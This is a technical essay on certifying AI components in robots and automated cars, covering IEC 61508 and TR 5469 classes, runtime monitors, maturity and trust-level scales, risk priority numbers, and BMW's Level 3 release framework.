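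That conclusion is too broad. The entry's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and its description, which Braband and Schäbe quote, deals mainly with using AI to forecast and correct faults. Detecting people or moving an arm is a different task, so the entry doesn't rule out a network that does either.

The other entries in the tables are a bigger obstacle. An annex to TR 5469 examines them one by one. Coding standards work for the software libraries that run a network, but they are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. Developers also have to trace each requirement through the design, which is hard for a requirement to detect every pedestrian because someone has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

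Some methods for conventional software are easy to apply to deep networks but lose most of their value. For example, testers check that their tests have executed every branch of a program. A deep network typically has no branches, so a single image can execute nearly all of its code while leaving nearly all of its behaviour untested.

The 2010 edition is still the published one. The general part of the third edition is still in development, and voting on it closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC registered the final draft of the software part in June 2026. According to TR 5469, the entry on AI is under review.

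### What an assurance case changes

A standards committee could write new tables of methods for AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), a report from the German research project ExamAI, gives two reasons why this would be difficult. First, the new methods for a given SIL should be as effective as the old ones, but the standards contain no measure of how effective the old ones are. Second, common classifiers get between one case in 1,000 and one in ten wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

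The error rates are a stronger objection for robots than this comparison suggests, because the per-demand scale doesn't apply to functions in frequent use. At the packing arm's 12 reaches an hour, a detector that missed one reach in 1,000 would fail about every 83 hours. Even SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

Adler and Klaes propose that the maker base its argument on the particular system. The maker first shows that conventional software could not reasonably do the network's job and that the rest of the system limits the harm from the network's errors. It then claims that the network's critical errors are as improbable as is reasonably practicable and that their remaining probability meets a target. The maker must also state every assumption. If an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, for example, the maker is assuming that their clothing lets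 enough heat through, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear. After deployment, the maker uses measurements to check that the claims and assumptions still hold.

An assurance case therefore replaces the prescribed methods but still needs a failure probability and the testing to support it. It also creates work that a checklist avoids. Experts who discussed the proposal in the project worried that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case, that suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets, and that very few people know both safety engineering and data science. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on techniques that quantify confidence in an assurance case.

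Assurance cases and integrity levels can work together. The scope of the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, allows a safety integrity level (SIL) for the hardware that runs any kind of AI software. In an assurance case, a maker could cite that SIL as evidence that the computer will keep working and use test statistics for the network's mistakes. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on the computer might wrongly assume that it covers the network too.

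### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well existing safety methods fit it and by what it does in the system. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I technology. They only partly cover Class II, but developers can fill the gap with methods such as extra verification and statistical testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

The usage level describes how the AI is connected to the safety function. The last column gives examples for a robot with a protective stop.

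| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that the scanner may be dirty |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the stop |
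| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions | A language model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner's mistakes change how often the stop has to act |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A voice assistant runs on a separate computer with no control over movement |

At levels A to C, the system must finish learning before it goes into use. It may continue to learn during use only at level D, which is also the only level where a maker can use Class III technology with the existing standards alone.

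Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. TR 5469 places the libraries that run a network in Class I if developers have reviewed them properly, and says the deep-learning model itself is likely to be in Class II or III. The distinction between Classes II and III is crucial, but TR 5469 bases it only on whether suitable methods exist. A small network that detects people in front of one fixed camera has a fair chance of reaching Class II. A vision-language-action model that follows any spoken instruction probably could not, because nobody can list the properties its developers would have to verify.

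The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 uses the same classes, covering Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says the first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part provides guidance. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots and leads work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, calls the specification "upcoming". Until the specification is finished, a maker with a Class II network has no settled requirements to certify against.

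### A SIL for a reinforcement-learning controller

Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) assigned a safety integrity level (SIL) to a learned controller in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cube by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards and penalties. They trained one version with ordinary rewards and a second with extra penalties for collisions and excessive speed. A safety expert at Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, took part in the assessment.

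They give this formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

$$\text{PFD} \approx \Big(1 - \sum_{s} \pi(s)\Big) \times (1 - \text{MTTF})$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the long-run probability that the arm is in safe state $s$, and MTTF is the mean time to failure, measured as the number of control steps per violation.

The formula subtracts the MTTF from 1, which is meaningless because the MTTF is a number of steps, and the result is negative whenever the MTTF is above one step. The safety-trained controller on the real arm had an MTTF of 742 steps, and Abbas and colleagues set $\pi$ to zero, so the formula gives a "probability" of −741. Their results table has 0.0013 instead, which is 1/742, so they evidently used the inverse of the MTTF. They set $\pi$ to zero because the failures were not hazardous, but zero means that the arm was never in a safe state. If it had always been in a safe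 state, the probabilities would have added up to 1 and the formula would have given a PFD of zero.

The corrected value is a rate of violations per control step, and the arm takes steps continuously, so it isn't a probability of failure on demand either. Even at one step a second, which is slow for a robot arm, one violation in 742 steps is about five an hour. SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

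Both controllers received SIL 2. In 20 real trials without an obstacle, the safety-trained controller averaged 0.40 collisions and 1.05 speed violations per trial, compared with 0.20 of each for the ordinary one. It grasped the cube five times, but only three times without a violation. Its MTTF over all the real trials was still higher, at 742 steps compared with 440 for the ordinary controller, which is possible only if its runs were much longer.

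Abbas and colleagues in effect measured how often a controller exceeds its limits. Each exceedance is a demand on a protective stop, and the safety integrity level (SIL) applies to that stop. The stop's designers can still use the count to estimate how often it will have to work.

### A person detector with two channels

A learned detector can also be the safety function. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built such a safety function from two identical low-cost computers that separately process camera images and produce stop signals. Each also monitors the other's voltage and checks for a regular signal from it. They aimed for PL d with Category 3, a structure in which no single fault disables the function.

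They used a language model during design to turn the text of the safety standard into a rule, which conventional software then applies while the robot runs:

$$d \ge v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\, d_{\text{brake}}$$

Before the stop signal, the person and robot can close a distance of at most $v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed at which they can approach each other and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time from camera image to stop signal. The distance $d$ between them must be at least this distance plus one and a half times the braking distance.

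The longest delay in 10,000 cycles was 58 milliseconds. In that time, a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second get 12 centimetres closer. Huang and colleagues treat this delay as the worst case, but by the zero-failure bound up to three cycles in 10,000 could be slower, which at 25 cycles a second is about one every two minutes. The software also orders an emergency stop when a cycle exceeds its time limit, which is better protection than relying on the longest measured delay.

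They also introduced faults on purpose. The system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because they had set a long delay to filter out brief disturbances. If a person and the robot were approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second, they would get 4 metres closer in that time. The second computer continues to work during the delay, but steam or glare could spoil its images too.

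These tests cover failures of the computers, but the paper doesn't report how often the detector misses people. PL d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a worker reaches in 12 times an hour, the detector may miss at most one reach in 12 million, even if nothing else fails. Demonstrating that directly takes about 36 million reaches without a miss. We can't assume the second channel would shorten the test, because the paper describes no difference between the two detectors, and a posture that causes one to miss a person would probably cause the other to miss them too. Huang and colleagues call their prototype a path towards PL d and don't claim certification. That is reasonable for the electronics, but the detector is much further from PL d.

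### A policy without a level

For critical uses, Braband and Schäbe recommend using a sufficiently simple conventional system with the necessary SIL to check every dangerous decision the AI makes and block the harmful ones. TR 5469 describes two such designs. In one, a monitor switches control to a conventional backup when it detects a problem. In the other, often called a safety cage, a supervisor keeps the network's commands within safe limits.

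Either design lets the maker retrain the policy without certifying it as safety software, but the policy's failure rate still matters. If retraining makes a planner propose unsafe paths ten times as often and the unchanged monitor misses the same share of them, collisions also become ten times as frequent.

TR 5469 places AI that changes the demand on a safety system at usage level C, where Class III technology still has no accepted methods. To claim level D, the maker would have to show that people are protected however badly the policy behaves, for example because the motor is too weak to injure anyone. If the robot relies on a monitor that misses a fixed share of unsafe paths, protection still depends on how often the policy produces them, so the maker also has to limit that rate and check the limit again after retraining.

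A monitor can also greatly reduce performance. According to TR 5469, simple limits on a network's output can be so restrictive that the network ends up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using a network. Adler and Klaes contrast an emergency stop with steering around a person, which would often let the robot keep working. But to do this safely, the safety function has to predict where the person will go, which requires the kind of complex perception that the design was meant to avoid.

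### Seeing the hazard in time

Even a perfect monitor needs enough distance to stop the robot. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, a mobile robot travels

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.4 metres. If a person can step out of a doorway one metre ahead, the robot has to slow to about 1.6 metres per second before it reaches the door, and further still if the person keeps walking towards it. The monitor therefore has to limit speed wherever its view is blocked, even when it sees nobody.

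A monitor also needs its own information about the hazard. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor designed to catch confident errors that raise no alarm. It checked the output of a neural network that had to detect pedestrians in camera images from a simulated car. Under the monitor's formal rule, if the network classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

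In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. This is a useful result for a monitor that uses less than 0.1% of the network's computing time, but with two misses in 31 failures, its true miss rate could be as high as 19% (95% upper bound).

In both missed cases, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. To apply this rule, the monitor needs data on which objects really are pedestrians. A simulator can supply that data, but on a real street it has to come from another sensor or detector. The original monitor could detect when a pedestrian disappeared from the network's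 output, as happened in one case of glare, but not when the network had never detected the pedestrian at all.

A monitor that uses a second sensor can still fail in the same cases as the policy, so the maker has to test the monitor on cases where the policy fails.

It also matters whether the AI can strengthen or weaken the protection. NVIDIA describes a system for forklifts that load trailers, where the forklift's own safety sensors often mistake the walls or cargo for obstacles and stop it. A learned perception system uses cameras in the building to track people in the loading area. If it finds nobody there while the forklift is inside the trailer, a simple decision program temporarily switches off the forklift's safety system. The program runs on a separate part of the chip that can support SIL 3 functions.

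Another monitor looks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and images unlike the training data, and restores the onboard protection when it finds them. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. However, if the network misses a worker in a clear, ordinary image, the decision program will follow its rules and switch off the protection. The AI is therefore part of the safety function, at usage level A1, and its miss rate needs the same evidence as that of any other person detector. If the cameras could only add stops, the forklift's own sensors would still be on to protect a worker the network missed.

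### When stopping is dangerous

Most protective stops are based on the assumption that a robot without power is harmless. This is roughly true of a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a robot carrying a patient can't safely let go. A gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load, while one that stays closed may keep hold of a trapped hand. Adler and Klaes warn that a shutdown can itself be critical in the wrong situation.

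TR 5469 therefore addresses whether the robot can still reach a safe state after the monitor detects a problem, given its inertia and any instability. One method is to calculate a set of states that a conventional controller can always keep the robot within. The policy controls the robot inside the set, and the monitor switches to the conventional controller before the robot leaves it. For a robot arm, the set might include every position and speed from which the brakes can stop it before it reaches a person.

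A walking humanoid has a much smaller set. A simple model treats it as a point mass at height $h$ that topples like an upside-down pendulum. If the mass is directly above the ankle and moves forward at speed $v$, the robot can come to rest only by supporting itself at a point

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the ankle, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the mass 0.9 metres up and a foot that reaches 15 centimetres in front of the ankle, the robot can stop without another step only below about 0.5 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the support point is 30 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to take at least one more step.

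The stop then depends on working motors, joint sensors, a balance sensor and a controller that can place the foot correctly. If that controller is the learned policy, the monitor has nothing independent to switch to. A conventional balance controller could take over, but it would need its own integrity level and would have to balance the robot from whatever posture the policy left it in.

Some hardware failures that count as safe in a fixed arm are also dangerous in a humanoid. If a joint drive loses power, a fixed arm stops, but a humanoid may fall on someone if the drive is in its knee. The earlier figure of $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour for each drive covered only failures to cut the power. A failure rate for a balance function must also include every failure that removes power, so the maker can't reuse the earlier figure.

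Makers can reduce the problem by making the robot lower itself before it cuts the power, fitting brakes and grippers that hold without power, or limiting the weight and height of the load. These measures help only if the robot has time to use them. Where a sudden fall remains possible, the maker can keep people out of reach. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone roughly that far away when it falls, so the protected area must extend at least 1.7 metres in every direction. That may be acceptable in a warehouse aisle, but a robot kept that far from people can't hand a resident a glass of water.

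## Can maturity scores and trust levels stand in for failure probabilities?

A robot is riskier if its maker has no procedure for approving software updates, but testers cannot count failures of governance the way they count collisions with people or dropped loads. The same is true of evidence quality and monitoring after installation. Several recent proposals therefore grade these dimensions on an ordinal scale, which ranks the grades without defining the distance between them, so level 4 is better than level 2 but cannot be read as twice as good.

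### Certification by maturity

A maturity model is a series of grades, each with a list of the practices or evidence needed to reach it. Software companies have long used one, Capability Maturity Model Integration, to rate their development processes. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) call for a similar model for machines such as drones and self-driving cars. They start from the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI published by NIST, the US standards institute, which include safety, security and privacy. Each characteristic is assessed at six stages of development, from requirements to monitoring, which makes 42 assessments in total.

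The sample scale for robustness has five levels. Level 1 means informal claims based on a few tests, and level 2 means documented tests of the identified operating conditions. At level 3, the developer uses measurements to choose tests and states numerical performance bounds. Level 4 requires formal statistical guarantees, and level 5 requires mathematical proofs that combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

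These levels grade the kind of evidence but don't specify a failure rate. Darling and colleagues mention conformal prediction as an example of a level 4 guarantee. This method outputs a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. A detector with a chosen probability of 90% and another with 99.9% could both reach level 4, although the first would leave out the right answer 100 times as often.

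The measure they work through is uncertainty quantification, which estimates how likely a network's output is to be wrong. It produces numbers and can trigger a response such as alerting an operator, and some versions come with proofs. They apply it to a system that detects drones in restricted airspace. They look for images that are difficult for the system, mainly by using ensembles, which count disagreement among several networks as uncertainty. They then generate similar synthetic images, retrain the networks and measure the uncertainty again.

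So far they report one preliminary finding, that the model is less likely to be correct when its uncertainty is high. They give no error rate and no figure for the strength of the relationship. Suppose a detector has high uncertainty on 100 of 1,000 images and gets 30 of those wrong. The finding would hold whether it got nine or 90 of the other 900 wrong. An operator who checked only the uncertain images would miss nine errors in the first case and 90 in the second. Both failures that Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor missed were also errors made with high confidence.

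Darling and colleagues did not grade the drone detector's maturity. They list as open questions what level of uncertainty should trigger an alert, how much synthetic testing is enough, and how to turn "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a maturity score. The case supports measuring uncertainty, but it doesn't yet test certification by maturity.

### Six levels of trust

The July 2026 survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale from T0 to T5 for the claims a maker can justify about a robot.

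| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, for example a demonstration with unreported resets or remote control |
| T1 | Predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with runtime monitoring, where people must still be able to take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified problems |
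| T4 | Several tasks in a validated domain, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change under control |

The assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety and residual risk, system assurance (such as hardware protection and fallbacks), sufficiency of evidence, and governance during deployment. The level can't exceed the "least adequately supported safety-critical dimension". A robot with a very general model may therefore stay at T1 or T2 if nobody monitors it properly, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4 within a narrow, well-tested domain. The level can also drop if the evidence expires, monitoring stops or an incident remains unresolved.

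The survey describes the scale as analytical, not as a certification scheme. It leaves the thresholds, the acceptable residual risk and the required evidence to standards for each domain. Residual risk is itself one of the scale's five dimensions, so an assessor needs an estimate of it to assign the level. The level therefore can't replace the estimate.

A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because the claim gets broader as well as stronger. A T1 arm with a weak motor, working behind a fence, might never injure anyone, while a T4 robot that moves among hospital patients all day could injure someone every few years and still be within the risk its regulator accepts.

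### A profile instead of a score

In the "deployment intelligence" proposal, Ando would publish a readiness vector, with a separate result for each of 13 dimensions. One dimension is task competence, four cover technical matters such as set-up and reliability, four cover people and organisations, and four cover safety, security, governance and updates. A single score would hide important differences. For example, a robot may have few collisions but depend on a trained engineer to keep restarting it, and a hospital delivery robot may navigate corridors well but still fail because the lifts are full.

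Ando treats five of the dimensions as gates: safety, security, governance, readiness for updates, and awareness of the limits of the site. A dimension becomes a gate if failing it would make deployment unacceptable however well the robot does its job. High maintenance costs usually don't qualify. The remaining dimensions can go into a weighted score. In its simplest form, a gated score is

$$\Psi = \prod_{g} I(s_g \ge \theta_g) \times \sum_{j} w_j s_j$$

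where $s_g$ is the evidence score for gate $g$ and $\theta_g$ is its minimum. The indicator $I$ is 1 if the score reaches the minimum and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed gate makes the whole result zero. The sum covers only the non-critical dimensions, with weights $w_j$.

Ando also asks researchers to state which dimensions they did not measure, and would not count those as failures. This is fair for a research paper, but if a certificate requires a pass on a dimension, the assessor should withhold that pass until someone supplies the evidence.

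### Average, product and minimum

Consider an invented delivery robot with grades from 1 to 5 on the survey's five dimensions. It gets 5 for capability, 2 for safety, and 4 each for system assurance, evidence and governance. Suppose a buyer gives capability a weight of 40% and each of the others 15%, and sets a pass mark of 3.5. The weighted average is

$$0.40 \times 5 + 0.15 \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4.1,$$

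a comfortable pass. The table compares it with the product and the minimum of the grades, and shows what happens when the grades change.

| Grades (capability, safety, then the rest) | Weighted average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4.10 | 640 | 2 |
| 5, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 3.95 | 320 | 1 |
| 2, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3.35 | 640 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 32 | 2 |

The robot still passes on the average with the lowest possible safety grade of 1, while a robot with excellent safety and poor task performance fails. Equal weights don't solve the problem, since the first robot would then score 3.6.

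Multiplying the grades penalises a low grade more heavily, but it gives the same score of 640 to a capable, unsafe robot and a safe, incapable one. Multiplication is correct for the success probabilities of independent dimensions, but a grade of 4 out of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of success.

The average and the product also depend on the number assigned to each grade. With equal weights, the original robot averages 3.8 and a robot with straight 3s averages 3.0. If the five grades were instead worth 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10 points, their order would be the same, but the robot with straight 3s would have the higher average, 8.0 to 7.6. An ordinal scale only ranks the grades, so it gives no reason to consider either set of points more correct.

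Relabelling can't change which robot has the lower minimum, as long as every dimension uses the same labels. That makes the minimum the best of the three for safety, but it doesn't rise when only the higher-scoring dimensions improve, so the original robot ties with one that has a 2 in everything. Using the minimum also assumes that a 2 in safety is comparable to a 2 in governance, and Darling and colleagues list comparability between characteristics as another open question.

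All these methods are used in practice. *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (2026), which grades digital models of industrial equipment, averages five component levels. Averaging is harmless when the purpose is to estimate a company's progress towards a complete model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives the whole system the rating of its worst development stage. The lowest rating, 1, means that the assessors had too little access to judge, and the next means that the system fell short of baseline expectations. An overall rating of 1 may therefore reflect limited access rather than a dangerous product, and readers can tell which only from the explanation of the ratings.

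*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) combines a weighted score with minimum requirements for each level. When the team graded 30 public software agents, the requirements, not the weights, determined the agents' levels. If the same holds for robots, a committee designing such a scale should focus on the minimum requirements.

### A warning from failure-mode analysis

Engineers have multiplied ordinal grades for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a product can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN), and many teams work on the failures with the highest RPNs first.

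Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, gives the simplest counterexample. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, compares a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect with a much milder one that is rare and hard to detect:

$$10 \times 1 \times 1 = 1 \times 1 \times 10.$$

Both get an RPN of 10, but only the first could kill someone. Kolhar adds that experienced engineers can use their judgement to correct for this in conventional software, but that doing so is harder with a neural network whose failures depend on context.

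The problem also occurs with less extreme ratings. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. Fifteen combinations share the value 360. One of them describes a fault that makes a car unsafe without warning and another describes a flaw in fit and finish, and both occur in about one vehicle in three. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* also criticises the RPN's uneven sensitivity to changes in the ratings. Raising one rating by a point adds 100 to the RPN if the other two are both 10, but only 1 if they are both 1.

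The error is easy to measure where the ratings have known probabilities behind them. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on proton therapy for cancer, reproduces a standard scale from medical physics. On this scale, an occurrence rating of 1 means 0.01% and a rating of 4 means 0.1%. For detection, a rating of 1 means that 0.01% of failures go unnoticed, and a rating of 4 means 1%. Take two failures of equal severity:

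$$\text{occurrence 1, detection 4:}\quad 0.0001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$
$$\text{occurrence 4, detection 1:}\quad 0.001 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-7}$$

The failures have equal RPNs, but the first happens unnoticed ten times as often. An analyst who has the probabilities should multiply those and ignore the ratings. The proton-therapy specialists still multiply the ratings as usual, for continuity with earlier work, but warn against reading the results as direct measurements of dose or clinical outcome.

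Wheeler instead proposes writing the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, and sorting failures by that code. On a five-point scale, a failure coded 511 then comes before one coded 455. This keeps cosmetic faults from outranking deadly ones, but it also puts a very rare catastrophe that is easy to catch ahead of a frequent, undetectable failure that is almost as severe. According to Quality Digest (2020), the car industry's newer manual similarly replaces the RPN with a priority matrix that gives severity the most weight. Even the older method in effect used severity as a gate, since it required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

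### What a grade can support

Grades can rank one robot above another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. If each robot is better in some dimension, the ranking depends on how the grades are combined. The grades also have to be repeatable. Naik and colleagues used language models as judges, and 27 of 30 agents got the same level when the judges saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. A one-level difference between two robots may therefore result from which evidence the assessor read.

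Requiring a minimum grade for certification works well when a missing practice would undermine the other evidence. For instance, if the maker keeps no record of software versions, nobody knows whether the network in the robot is the one that passed the tests. An assessor can refuse a certificate over the missing records without estimating how many injuries they would cause. If the assessor publishes the individual grades and not just the total, the maker can also see which practices to improve.

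To support a claim about harm per hour, the assessor has to replace a grade such as "monitoring: level 4" with something that can be used to calculate a rate, such as the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose that one faulty update a year raises a robot's rate of hazardous failures from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour until the maker reverses it. If the maker takes a day to notice and reverse the update, the average rate over the year is about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. If it takes 30 days, the average is about $9.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, about seven times as high.

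Researchers could also try to learn what failure rate each grade corresponds to. Ando suggests recording readiness profiles at the start of pilot projects, then checking whether robots with better profiles need fewer human interventions per hour. Nobody has yet done this on a large scale. This approach is feasible for interventions because they are common, but injuries are much rarer. Linking a grade to a rate below $10^{-6}$ injuries per hour would take about 3 million injury-free hours from robots with that grade, as many as it would take to test one type of robot directly. The result would be an average for the group, and a new robot with the same grade could be far more dangerous.

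## How did one carmaker use both routes to release a system?

BMW used both failure probabilities and integrity levels to release Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives a car through motorway traffic jams while the driver does something else. Werling and colleagues, who work at BMW, two other companies and the Technical University of Munich, say that their framework supported the system's development, release and regulatory approval. They explain it with simple examples that sacrifice some realism, especially in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method and do not measure the safety of BMW's car.

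### The product and its risk limit

At Level 3 of the six-level SAE scale of driving automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. BMW began fitting its Level 3 system to the 7 Series in Germany in 2024, for €6,000. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the system worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separate carriageways, and drivers could write emails or watch videos. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the car came to a controlled stop. BMWBLOG adds that the system did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C.

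*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the approval rules for such systems. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In situations without a detailed rule, it must limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer demonstrates this to a technical service, which inspects the safety approach and checks the results of set tests. These clauses describe how the car should behave but don't give a failure rate.

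BMW's numerical limit comes from a principle called positive risk balance, under which the system must injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same conditions. Werling and colleagues compare injury rates $\lambda$ per hour at three levels of severity, with a safety factor $k_s$:

$$k_s\,\lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}}, \qquad k_s > 1$$

In Werling and colleagues' example, human drivers cause 10 deaths and 140 severe injuries in a billion hours. The system must therefore stay below $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour and $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The example leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The comparison is fair only if the human figures also leave out such collisions.

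### From a list of hazards to a failure probability

The analysts pair each traffic situation with an error the car might make, regardless of cause, such as failing to brake. At this stage they consider only conditions that affect the consequences of the error. Rain makes the car more likely to miss an obstacle, but they leave that until later because they are asking what happens once the car has failed to brake. This keeps the list of pairs manageable, although Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee it is complete.

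Some hazards are rare enough to need no protection. Werling and colleagues assume that one tree falls across a German motorway every five years. The chance that it lands just in front of a car using the system is about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, and one such collision in ten causes a severe injury. The resulting $6 \times 10^{-10}$ severe injuries per hour is 0.4% of the limit, so they accept the risk. Changing the product is a better response to other hazards. In another example, automatic lane changes would require a lower failure rate than the planned sensors could realistically achieve, so the makers drop the feature.

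The partly blocked lane, used earlier to compare failure rates with ASILs, needs a safety requirement. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes, the car ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly faces an obstacle. If this happens once every 50 hours and there is one death for every ten collisions, a car that never reacted would cause 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours.

Werling and colleagues allow this hazard $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, a tenth of the total for human drivers. The largest acceptable failure probability per encounter is then

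$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or one failure in two million encounters. Yet ISO 26262 gives the same hazard only ASIL B, the second-lowest level.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Part of the difference comes from the risk limit built into the tables. ISO 26262 doesn't state this limit, but Werling and colleagues reconstruct it as being of the same order of magnitude as a limit derived from minimum endogenous mortality. This principle allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. For a car driven 400 hours a year, the principle gives a limit of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour.

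The built-in limit is the same for every hazard, however many hazards the product has. Positive risk balance limits the total risk from all hazards, so each hazard is allowed only a share of it. The share for the blocked lane is 1/25 of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. If the analysts had used $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ instead, they could have allowed $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ collisions per hour, within the band for SIL 2, the second-lowest level in IEC 61508. The two scales don't convert exactly, but the choice of risk limit seems to explain much of the gap.

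The two results also apply to different kinds of failure. ASIL B determines how carefully developers must look for faults in the software and hardware, but it doesn't limit how often a network without programming errors may overlook a half-hidden vehicle. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Engineers who test enough will always find cases that violate it, and they can't fix every case as they would a bug.

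The framework uses integrity levels for software and hardware faults because engineers have no generally accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. It uses statistics for the performance limits of perception and control. Developers may accept a performance shortfall only if a variable in the risk model represents it.

This division is sensible, but it leaves software faults out of the calculated risk. In the simulation, for example, the program that compares the sensors' votes always works as specified. The integrity level also has limited influence on the networks that detect obstacles, which BMW developed under ISO/PAS 8800. This guide to AI safety in road vehicles recommends the same methods at every level. Most of the evidence for the learned parts therefore has to come from the statistics.

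### Three sensor channels

To demonstrate a failure rate of at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per encounter directly, with 95% confidence, the maker would need six million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 300 million hours of driving. Werling and colleagues instead use the two-out-of-three vote among camera, radar and lidar described earlier. Each channel tracks obstacles, calculates a safe distance for the car's current speed, and votes for emergency braking if an obstacle is too close.

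A separate comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and does the ordinary driving. The emergency mechanism acts only if the comfort channel doesn't respond strongly enough, so the developers can keep the emergency mechanism simple. BMW's actual car used a somewhat more complicated design that switched to a safe fallback path when at least two channels detected a violation.

In the example, testers re-enact the blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track. The sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times respectively, as in the earlier pedestrian example, so the failure probability under independence is again $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or 22 times the target. By the same method, the testers would need about 2,450 runs in which no sensor misses the obstacle to reach the target. Even then, the result would hold only if the sensors fail independently.

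### Replacing blanket independence

Werling and colleagues look for the conditions that make failures coincide and include them in the model. For example, radar and lidar can both miss stationary objects, and a slippery road can defeat both the steering and the emergency stop meant to protect against a steering failure. Trucks are sometimes hard to track because of their length, and they also change how well the car protects its occupants in a crash. Multiplying an average tracking error by an average injury risk would therefore underestimate the risk.

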